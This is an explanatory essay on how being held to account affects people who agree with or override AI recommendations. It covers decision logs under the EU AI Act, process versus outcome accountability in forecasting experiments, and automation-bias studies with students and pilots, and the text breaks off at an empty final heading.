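# How being held to account affects people whose agreement or disagreement with AI is recorded

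## Accountability and the record of human–AI disagreement

A decision log records what an AI system recommended, what a person then decided, and any reason the person gave. Many workplaces now keep one. People whose decisions are logged know that someone may later compare them with the AI's recommendations, and this may change what they decide. They might disagree with the AI less often, disagree more often, or examine the case more carefully. Long before AI systems reached offices and hospitals, psychologists were studying how people's judgment changes when they expect to have to justify it, and predictions about decision logs start from that work.

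Take an invented example. A self-employed electrician asks a bank for a loan of €12,000. The loan officer reads the file and enters a provisional view, the bank's AI system then displays its recommendation, and the officer makes the final decision. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI recommendation | Refuse (estimated chance of default: 19%) |
| Officer's first judgment | Approve |
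| Final decision | Approve |
| Reason | Income fell in spring because of a broken wrist; invoices since July are back to normal |
| Possible later readers | Team leader, internal auditor, financial supervisor, a court |

The approval is an override, a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Refusing the loan would have raised the officer's agreement rate, the share of cases in which her final decision matches the recommendation. Without the row for the first judgment, a reader cannot tell whether an officer agreed with the machine from the start or gave way after seeing its recommendation.

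One of the two possible mistakes is also easier to detect than the other. If the electrician defaults, an auditor reviewing the bad loans will find a record that the machine was right and the officer was wrong. But no later event will reveal that the officer refused an electrician who would have repaid.

### Why organisations keep these records

Some of the reasons for keeping records are practical. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool in about 32 person-hours, partly to trace errors that customers had reported and partly to prepare for European law. Security is another reason. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, under which audit logs of an AI system's security-critical actions should record who approved the action, when, and with what outcome. Commercial and research tools have since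 added similar records. The review step in *Traccia* (2026), a logging platform, stores the decision to approve, the reviewer's identity and any comments.

The European Union's AI Act adds legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. A bank would keep the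 logs with the records that financial law already requires.

None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to log an override or the reason for it. The log must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Writers on compliance disagree about whether such a limited record is enough. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) holds that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail as evidence that anyone could oversee the system effectively. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 itself where people and AI work together. It proposes recording oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision. The Act's wording favours the narrower reading, since it requires the log to identify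 human checkers only in the biometric case. But an employer that wants to prove its staff can overrule the AI in practice has a reason to log more than the Act requires. Regulators may also examine the logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points to Article 21, under which a provider must open the logs it controls to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators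 explained that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. Today's logs therefore exist because employers chose to keep them or because some other law requires them.

### What accountability means

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or answer for a decision to someone who can reward or punish. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, distinguish who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. Keeping a log does not settle any of these questions, and an entry that nobody reads may create no accountability. But because accountability depends on what a person expects, an officer who wrongly believes that the auditors read everything will still feel fully accountable.

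An evaluator can hold a person accountable for how they reached a decision, whatever its result (process accountability), or for how well the decision turned out, however they reached it (outcome accountability). At the bank, an evaluator judging process would ask whether the officer checked the invoices, while one judging outcomes would count defaults on the loans she approved. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that most real systems mix the two.

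Defenders of process accountability say outcomes depend heavily on luck, so judging people by results largely rewards or punishes them for luck. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that people come to follow process rules by rote and put their effort into looking rigorous. Outcome measures can also be manipulated. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying early for services. Experiments with forecasters have since compared the two forms directly. A decision log's reason field holds evidence about process, but if auditors open the log only after a loan has gone bad, officers will experience it as accountability for outcomes.

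### When answering to others improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or increases bias. They concluded that self-critical, effortful thinking is most likely under a rather demanding set of conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must care about accuracy, care more about the process than about any particular outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

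When these conditions are missing, people respond to accountability in other ways. People who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its view. People who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. People who see the audience as illegitimate may assert their own opinion more forcefully or stop trying. Tetlock summed up the research in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

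One of the experiments behind this account shows how the effects arise and how large they are. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised one group complete confidentiality. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions on tape to another participant, whose politics were either unknown or known to be liberal or conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the four policies, and the others did so afterwards. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", roughly how far a person recognises several sides of a question and connects them. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain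 crimes deserve death but feared executing the innocent scored 3.

Among those who wrote before rating the policies, accountability to an audience with unknown views raised average complexity from 1.56 to 2.05. An audience with known views had little effect on complexity but shifted opinions toward its own. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, the average was 4.80 in the confidential group, 5.49 before a liberal audience and 4.37 before a conservative one. Among those who had already rated the policies, accountability to an audience with unknown views lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39 because they were defending themselves.

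These changes are small and at the bottom of the scale, and the questions had no correct answers, so more complex thought did not necessarily mean better judgment. The experiment isolates the effects of the audience's views and of prior commitment, but not of the warning's timing, since every accountable participant knew about the coming conversation before taking a stand. Tetlock and colleagues were surprised that opinions shifted towards the listener only among people who had written out their thoughts first. They inferred that participants had tried to imagine the listener's view and partly absorbed it. If so, a loan officer with time to reflect could talk herself into sincerely agreeing with the machine, without feeling that she had given in.

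Laboratory findings on process accountability may also be hard to apply to offices. Patil and colleagues observe that most experiments deliberately left participants unsure which procedures the evaluator would approve of, whereas employees usually know. They argue that when the approved procedure is clear, process accountability may lead people to follow it even when it is poor. Small changes of wording could matter too, since "we ask that you explain" conveys a different relationship from "you will be required to explain". *Do the Right Thing* reports evidence from working professionals that fits the worry about conformity. Staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, and accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

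### Three predictions for a decision log

A log meets only some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Staff normally know about it before they decide, which favours careful thought. But the loan officer can probably guess her readers' views, because the bank paid for the AI system and its recommendation is a fair clue to what a manager will find acceptable. If she goes along with the recommendation for that reason, the log will reduce the number of overrides, including correct ones.

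A record of agreement can also give an officer a reason to disagree with the AI now and then for show. An inspector looking for proof of human oversight may read a perfect agreement rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, and a manager may wonder why the officer is needed. Recording her first judgment could make her look more independent too, because once "approve" is on file under her name, she may put her effort into defending it.

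The hopeful prediction is that the loan officer will check the machine's answers more carefully. This becomes likely if the people reading the record understand lending, care how she reached the decision and have given no hint of whose side they will take. More careful checking should change which of the machine's answers she overrides, but it doesn't imply that she will override more or fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that she handles 100 applications with two possible answers each, and that the machine is wrong in 20 of them.

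| | Overrides where the AI is wrong (of 20) | Overrides where the AI is right (of 80) | Agreement rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 10 | 8 | 82% | 82 |
| Fewer overrides | 5 | 4 | 91% | 81 |
| Visible independence | 14 | 20 | 66% | 74 |
| More careful checking | 15 | 3 | 82% | 92 |

Careful checking produces ten more correct decisions than having no log, but the agreement rate is the same. A researcher or manager who counts overrides without knowing who was right would miss the improvement. In many jobs, people never find out who was right, or find out only in some cases.

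### A simple model of blame

The pull towards or away from the machine can be put as arithmetic. What follows is an illustration, with invented numbers. A person thinks that the AI is wrong with probability q. A mistaken override brings blame c_o, mistaken agreement brings blame c_a, and writing a reason for an override costs j, in the same units. The expected costs are then:

- overriding: (1 − q) × c_o + j
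- agreeing: q × c_a

Overriding carries less expected blame when q > (c_o + j)/(c_a + c_o).

When mistaken overrides and mistaken agreement bring equal blame and there is nothing to write, the threshold for overriding is a 0.5 probability that the machine is wrong, so the person sides with whichever answer seems likelier. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as mistaken agreement, and writing adds a small burden (c_o = 3, c_a = 1 and j = 0.2), the threshold rises to 0.8. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame will then go along with the machine even when she is 70% sure that it is wrong. If mistaken agreement instead brings twice as much blame as a mistaken override, and there is nothing to write (c_o = 1, c_a = 2 and j = 0), the threshold falls to 0.33, and she overrides some recommendations that she thinks are probably right.

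The effort of writing a reason, j, affects the choice because only an override requires one. If the form required an equally laborious reason for agreeing, j would cancel out of the comparison. If j exceeds c_a, the threshold rises above 1 and no degree of confidence justifies an override.

Careful checking changes q. If an officer phones the electrician's customers, q may move from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1, and either result makes the decision easier at almost any threshold. Blame alone changes only the threshold, but a log could both prompt more careful checking and shift the threshold, so a rise in overrides may reflect both better information and a changed fear of blame.

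The amounts of blame also depend on which mistakes anyone can discover. When the bank's system recommends refusal, mistaken agreement turns away a good borrower and no one finds out, so c_a is close to zero and approving the loan is never the safe choice. When the system recommends approval, a mistaken override is the error that goes undiscovered. With c_o at zero, c_a at 3 and j at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.07, and a slight doubt is enough to refuse. The same officer, under the same log, would defer to the system when it recommends refusal and overrule it when it recommends approval, in both cases to avoid a default that an auditor can find.

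## Forecasters held to account for their reasoning or their results

A bank that keeps a decision log can judge its loan officers on the reasons they wrote or on how their loans turned out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month experiment on this choice. The researchers asked volunteers to predict world events and varied what they were held accountable for. The experiment did not involve loans or AI.

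The experiment was part of a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They gave a probability, which they could justify in writing and revise until the question closed. The main experiment had 1,850 participants, an unusual group in which 78% were men and 94% had completed four years of higher education.

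### Four conditions

Before learning how the researchers would judge them, these participants took a 90-minute online course on guidelines known as CHAMPS KNOW. The CHAMPS part concerns reasoning about probability. Forecasters should look for comparison classes (how often similar events have happened before), hunt for information, adjust their forecasts over time, look for mathematical models, hold post-mortems on past forecasts and select questions where effort is likely to help. The KNOW part concerns politics. Forecasters should know the power players and the norms and protocols of institutions, and consider other perspectives, such as popular movements, and wildcards, meaning surprises that nobody can foresee. Following this advice does not commit a forecaster to any particular probability.

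The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their reasoning, their results or both. A control group on a separate platform was not held accountable for either.

| Condition | What counted | Feedback during the season |
|---|---|---|
| Process | How well they went about forecasting | Monthly process score and examples of good justifications |
| Outcome | Accuracy alone | Accuracy score whenever a question closed |
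| Hybrid | Process and accuracy, weighted equally | Both kinds of score |
| Control | Nothing | None |

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it measured activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the competition, such as making more forecasts per question, linking to sources and opening relevant news stories. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which activities counted, which made it harder to manipulate. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated the written justifications for usefulness and for insightful use of the guidelines. These raters could not see the writer's name or the probability the writer had given. About 11 people, on average, rated each justification.

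People in all three accountable groups recorded probabilities and written reasons, but the groups differed in which part of that record counted towards their evaluation. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of what an evaluator judges. It does not show what would happen if nobody kept a record.

### Results beat reasoning, and the gap grew

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

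The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The difference between the outcome and process groups is 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The gap was smaller when the researchers scored forecasters individually, and the overall difference in individual scores was not statistically significant on a second measure, which used the distance from the truth instead of its square.

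The control group did much worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28 for outcome-accountable forecasters on the same separate platform. This gap, 0.49 standard deviations, is harder to interpret. The paper describes a random split on this platform, but according to its results section, assignment to the control group was not random. The control group also received no training, though that probably does not explain the gap, since untrained forecasters held accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, as good as the trained ones. Feedback might explain it, because people who regularly learn how accurate they were can improve whether or not anyone else is judging them, and the control group received no such feedback.

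The comparison between process and outcome accountability is more reliable because assignment was random, although more people dropped out of the process group. Among forecasters who worked alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. If weaker forecasters were more likely to leave, the higher dropout rate would have made the process group look better than it was.

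Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help forecasters at first, because good guidelines keep beginners from making common mistakes, and to hold them back later. But individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season. The outcome group was more accurate on later questions, and in the averaged forecasts its lead also widened between the opening and closing of a typical question. Individual hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, though their averaged forecasts were slightly less accurate by some measures.

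The researchers favour the explanation that people who answer for results are free to try different methods and keep what works, while people who answer for their reasoning keep checking whether it looks right. The experiment did not test this directly. The guidelines themselves do not seem to have been the problem, since in every accountable group the forecasters who more often reported using them were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to report using them and still had the worst scores of the three. Some of its members may have put effort into earning process points that would have been more useful on the forecast.

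The forecasters were also well placed to learn from their results. They had many questions, each with a clear answer, and received scores about three times a month. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the same advantage would appear with less feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Judging her on outcomes would put her under pressure but give her little to learn from.

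### More convincing reasons

Process accountability did improve the sharing of knowledge. The outside forecasters who rated the justifications could change their own forecasts after reading them. They did so after 10.6% of readings when the writer was accountable for process, 9.9% when the writer was in the hybrid group, and 8.2% when the writer was accountable only for outcomes. These changes made the reader's forecast more accurate 85% of the time, regardless of the writer's group. That comes to about 90 improved forecasts per 1,000 readings for process-accountable writers and 70 for outcome-accountable ones.

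The process group's reasons persuaded more people, but the average improvement per change was the same for all three groups, so those reasons were no more informative to the people they persuaded. This is unsurprising, because readers' ratings made up half of the process score, whereas the outcome group gained nothing by explaining itself well.

An auditor who reads a loan officer's reasons is in a similar position to these readers. If the bank scores officers on their written reasons, those reasons will probably become more convincing, even when the decisions are mistaken. More persuasive advice was useful in the tournament because most of it pointed in the right direction. In a bank where officers often override the AI wrongly, more convincing reasons could make bad overrides harder to spot.

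### The laboratory case for judging the process

The tournament result conflicts with most of the earlier laboratory evidence. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Participants who had to justify how they made their judgments gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Accountability for outcomes mainly added variation unrelated to the right answer. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance.

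The advantage of process accountability over outcome accountability also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments in what they call elemental tasks, where each cue contributes its own amount to the answer, as when a bank adds points for income and for years in business. The advantage disappeared in configural tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on another. For example, a large debt might be a bad sign in a shrinking firm but harmless in a growing one.

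Their explanation is that answering for the process makes people analyse more carefully how each cue relates to the answer. People often handle configural cases by recalling similar cases as wholes, and having to explain themselves doesn't improve that. Patil and colleagues state the result more strongly in their 2014 chapter, saying that outcome accountability improves performance on configural tasks. The abstract by de Langhe and colleagues supports only the weaker conclusion that process accountability loses its advantage on these tasks.

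In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga repeated the elemental task and found a difference in the same direction, but it was about half as large as the original and the statistical evidence was much weaker. This literature has almost no independent replications, so the size of the advantage of process accountability in the laboratory is uncertain. Studies that only compare the two forms also cannot show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability did harm.

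Many of these comparisons were also lopsided. Patil and colleagues point out that participants answering for process, unlike most employees, rarely knew what the evaluator would approve of. Those answering for outcomes often knew, for example, that the researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model or with experts' judgments. Participants answering for process also usually expected an interview about how they had decided, while some of those answering for outcomes expected only the chance of a bonus. The interview may have made people feel that the researchers respected their thinking.

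Sluga replies that an arrangement found only in laboratories could still be worth copying. A bank could ask its officers to explain their reasoning without telling them what a good explanation looks like. This seems feasible for the reason field of a log, but harder for the decision itself, because the officers can see the AI's recommendation and know who bought the system.

### Conformity errors and deviation errors

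In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) tested what happens when there is a prescribed rule. They used a multiple-cue probability-learning task, in which people repeatedly predict an outcome from several cues and learn after each prediction what happened. The cues are informative but never certain, so even the best possible rule is sometimes wrong.

A forecaster can stick too closely to the rule, which is a conformity error, or stray too far from it, which is a deviation error. Process accountability encouraged conformity errors, because a person who answers for process can defend a wrong prediction by pointing to the rule. Outcome accountability encouraged deviation errors, because a person who answers for results has a reason to try something else whenever the rule fails, even if the failure was bad luck.

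Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. Suppose a rule predicts which of 100 loan applicants will repay and which will default, and nothing else in their files helps predict this.

| What the officer does | Correct if the rule is right in 80 cases | Correct if the rule is right in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 80 | 40 |
| Departs from it in 20 cases picked at random | 68 | 44 |
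| Always departs from it | 20 | 60 |

An officer with the good rule will still see it fail 20 times. If she responds by departing from it now and then, she will make 12 fewer correct decisions on average. The figures in the last column could describe a rule that worked until the economy changed, and in that case the serious mistake is to keep following it. Both rules fail sometimes, so the two situations can look alike over a handful of cases, and an officer needs a long run of results to tell them apart.

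Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rule is and how much of the outcome is unpredictable. Sluga similarly concludes from their work that when the prescribed standard is wrong for the task, people held accountable for outcomes perform better.

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) reports an earlier experiment in which participants received an explicit rule for combining the cues. Those who were held accountable for the accuracy of their judgments used the rule less and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues' 2014 chapter takes this as a sign that outcome accountability can lead people to compensate for inadequate procedures. But using a rule less is an improvement only when the person has found a better one, so lower use alone is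 equally consistent with ingenuity and deviation error.

### Colleagues, goals and independence

In two further studies, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers varied the norms of the group. Self-focused norms reduced the excessive conformity that came with process accountability, and other-focused norms reduced the excessive deviation that came with outcome accountability. The same log might therefore have different effects in two branches of a bank. Adding process accountability could make officers even more reluctant to depart from a rule in a branch where everyone defers to the group, while adding outcome accountability could make officers too willing to depart from it in a branch of individualists.

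The effect of being held to account also depends on what a person is trying to achieve. Tetlock and colleagues had shown that people tend to shift towards the known views of an audience they must answer to, and Quinn and Schlenker (2002) looked for an exception. They used a priming exercise to focus participants either on getting along with others or on being accurate. Participants then made a business decision after learning that a member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was in fact a poor one. Some expected to explain their choice to that person. Among these accountable participants, those primed for accuracy were able to resist the poor solution.

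The finding suggests that the loan officer, who can guess that her manager trusts the AI system, won't necessarily conform to his view if she is mainly trying to get the loan right. But a brief laboratory exercise reproduces little of what is at stake in a career. Her manager will also decide on her promotion, and a reminder that accuracy matters may not outweigh that.

### From rules to AI recommendations

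Following a prescribed rule in these experiments resembles agreeing with an AI, and departing from the rule resembles overriding one. The resemblance is weakest when the person has information that the AI lacks, because in a cue-learning task the person and the rule normally use the same cues. The loan officer in the bank example knows that the electrician broke his wrist, which may not be in the AI's data. The experiments closely match overrides based on a hunch about figures the AI has already used, but not overrides based on a fact like this.

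A written rule also lets people see how the cues are combined, so they may notice when it no longer suits the circumstances. An AI system may recommend a refusal without giving a usable reason. The officer then has to judge the system's reliability from its record, and the supplier may change the system before that record is long enough to be useful.

Process accountability could mean two things in a bank. Managers might expect officers to check invoices, consider how similar businesses have fared and revise their view when new facts arrive. That would resemble the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines, which leave the answer open. Or managers might regard following the recommendation as the correct procedure and treat every override as an exception to explain. The experiments by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that this second policy would produce conformity errors, whatever reasons officers enter in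 the log.

Researchers have begun to study these pressures with AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance on AI partly to misaligned incentives in how people and AI systems usually work together, and compares the effects of different incentive schemes. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment, addresses accountability more directly. Participants predict demand for a product from two numbers, with or without an AI tool, and the researchers vary participants' trust in the tool separately from their accountability for its errors. The trial began in October 2025 and is listed as ending in December 2027.

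## Pilots and students answerable for their use of automated advice

The forecasters in the tournament had no machine to check. In the 1990s, psychologists working on aviation studied whether people check an automated aid more often when they expect to answer for how they use it. Computers were then doing much of the monitoring in airliners, and crews sometimes acted on a computer's message without checking it against the instruments.

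These researchers use the term "automation bias" for two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

A loan officer at the bank could make both kinds of error. If the AI system raises no alarm about a forged invoice and she therefore doesn't check it, she makes an omission error. If the system recommends refusal because the applicant has no savings, and she agrees although the bank statement in the file shows €8,000, she makes a commission error. The log would have an entry for the refusal because there was a recommendation to agree with, but it might have none for the forged invoice because the system recommended nothing about it.

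### A flight task with a fallible assistant

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task the group gave to 80 undergraduates. Each student sat in front of a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, they pressed a coloured button whenever a small square moving across a map passed a marked point. In a third, they watched gauges, pressing a button when one entered its red zone and a reset button when three did so at once.

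The last quarter was for an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told the student what to do. Half the students worked without the aid. Over eight runs of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that it could fail in both ways, and had told them that the map and gauges were always right. Students who checked the map and gauges could therefore avoid every error that the aid might lead them to make.

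| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two unaided figures from the total.)

Overall, students who used the aid got five more events right out of 100 than students without it. But they missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

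On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They followed the aid despite underestimating its accuracy, so blind faith does not explain their behavior.

Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, although the report's text describes these last correlations the other way round. These correlations don't establish what caused what. A low estimate of the aid's mistakes could have led students to stop checking the gauges, but it could just as easily have resulted from not checking, because students who don't look at the gauges notice fewer of the mistakes.

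### Making students answerable

If people make these errors because they have handed responsibility to the machine, holding them accountable should reduce the errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students and a fallible aid. Participants had a lower rate of automation bias when they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

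The experimenters attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to people failing to take the contrary information into account and partly to people believing that the aid had better judgment. Accountability can plausibly make people look at the gauges more often, but it less obviously helps someone who sees the contradiction and concludes that the computer must be right.

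The experiment varied whether students had to answer for their work, and their behaviour changed, but it did not vary whether anyone kept a record. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, also notes that in the earlier research the experimenter posed as an authority figure and stayed for the session. People comply more readily with an authority who is close by, so the effect could be weaker for a loan officer whose log an auditor may open next spring.

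Checking was also unusually useful in this kind of task, because the students had instruments they knew were always right. An officer who doubts a credit recommendation can look at invoices and phone customers, but may still not know whether the recommendation is right.

Accounts of this research sometimes call the students pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) first describes the participants in the comparison of aided and unaided students as student volunteers, but a few paragraphs later calls them "the automated and non-automated pilots". The mistake is easy to make because, in a two-person version of the task, the researchers gave one student the role of pilot and the other that of co-pilot. The distinction matters because the same group also tested real pilots and got a different result.

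### Professional pilots

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights that offered chances to make both kinds of error. All the pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The researchers held some of the pilots accountable, but their performance did not differ significantly from that of the rest.

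Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had described a similar association in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In two groups of participants, those who saw themselves as accountable showed less of the bias.

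Nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable, and those who do may be the kind who check things regardless. Their checking therefore doesn't show that accountability works once people take it to heart. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 conscientious pilots check 80% of the aid's messages and 12 others check 40%, and that feeling accountable changes neither figure. If ten of the conscientious pilots and two of the others feel accountable, those who feel accountable will check about 73% of messages on average, and the rest about 47%.

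| Group | Conscientious | Others | Average share of messages checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel accountable | 10 | 2 | 73% |
| Do not feel accountable | 2 | 10 | 47% |

The feeling of accountability caused none of the 26-percentage-point difference. Random assignment guards against such a difference by spreading conscientious pilots roughly evenly across the groups. When Mosier and colleagues compared the groups they had created themselves, the difference was not significant.

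Pilots may also say they feel accountable because they remember checking carefully, so the checking could shape the answer. The researchers carried out this analysis after the fact, and anyone who searches a set of questionnaire answers for something that goes with good performance has a fair chance of finding it.

The null result is ambiguous. A moderate effect can fail to reach significance in a small sample. Airline pilots also already answer to employers, regulators and passengers' families, so the comparison group lacked only the accountability that the experimenters added. If this existing accountability explains the result, a decision log would change the behaviour of experienced professionals less than that of students or new recruits, who start out less accountable.

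Aviation Today describes another simulation, of flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the display showed a false engine fire warning. The pilots had heard beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. An evaluator who only asked them how to handle such a warning, without checking the flight data, would not have discovered the mistake.

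### Reminders of duty and warnings about error

Holding people accountable requires somebody to evaluate them, so an employer might hope that telling staff to check would work as well. Skitka's report includes a test of this with 144 students, who performed the flight task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and also had to verify. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

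Only the lesson about errors reduced how often students obeyed wrong instructions. Students who received it obeyed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. The word on the screen had no detectable effect, and neither did a second crew member, although both members were responsible for monitoring. Another person in the room apparently does not have the same effect as someone who will ask questions, and may even give students someone else to rely on. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors.

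*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast in recruitment. Participants chose between job applicants with the help of an AI system. Before starting, they received either general information, information about errors the system could make, or information about their own responsibility for the decision. The experiment crossed these three conditions with two levels of detail in the on-screen data. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, 93 people saw a dashboard with a suitability score, a summary of each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and a conversation between the applicant and a chatbot. To verify the score, they had to open more detailed pages.

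People who knew that the system could make errors did more of this checking, but people who had read that they were responsible did not, which the researchers had not expected. Those who checked more also picked more suitable applicants, so the checking seems to have helped, though this too is a correlation.

With about 31 people per message, the study could have missed a modest effect of the responsibility message. The message was also a weak form of accountability, because reminding people that they are responsible does not imply that anyone will ask about their decision. Kupfer and colleagues' message resembles a sentence in many organisations' AI policies saying that the final decision rests with the human. Their result suggests that such a sentence alone is unlikely to produce much checking. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement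 has better support, provided that employers meet it by teaching people how the particular system goes wrong.

### When the aid is often wrong

The aid in the flight task was right 88% of the time, whereas Shah and Bliss (2017) varied both reliability and accountability in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* Fifty-two undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake could mean firing on their own side or failing to recognise an enemy. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and some of them were held accountable for their performance.

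Students with the poorer aid made more identification errors. Among accountable students, that difference disappeared.

This could mean either that accountable students caught the poor aid's additional mistakes or that they ignored the aid altogether. Over 100 cases, the poor aid would give 40 wrong answers and the better one 20, so a student who simply copied the advice would make twice as many errors with the poor aid. A student who checked the advice well could close that gap, and a student who ignored it would do equally well with either version. Total errors cannot distinguish the two explanations, but separate counts for right and wrong advice, as in the flight task, could. A bank would face the same problem if its officers' results became less dependent on the quality of its AI system, and it might be paying for advice that its officers ignored.

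Shah and Bliss's result also implies that accountability helps less when the aid is very accurate. If a system errs once in 200 cases, a vigilant person has few errors to catch and must check many cases to find each one.

Wilkins counted only two published studies of accountability with automation, the 2000 experiment and this one, and both favoured accountability. That count omits the pilot study, which had a null result, so it makes the evidence for accountability look stronger than it is across all the experiments.

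### Interviews, money and audiences

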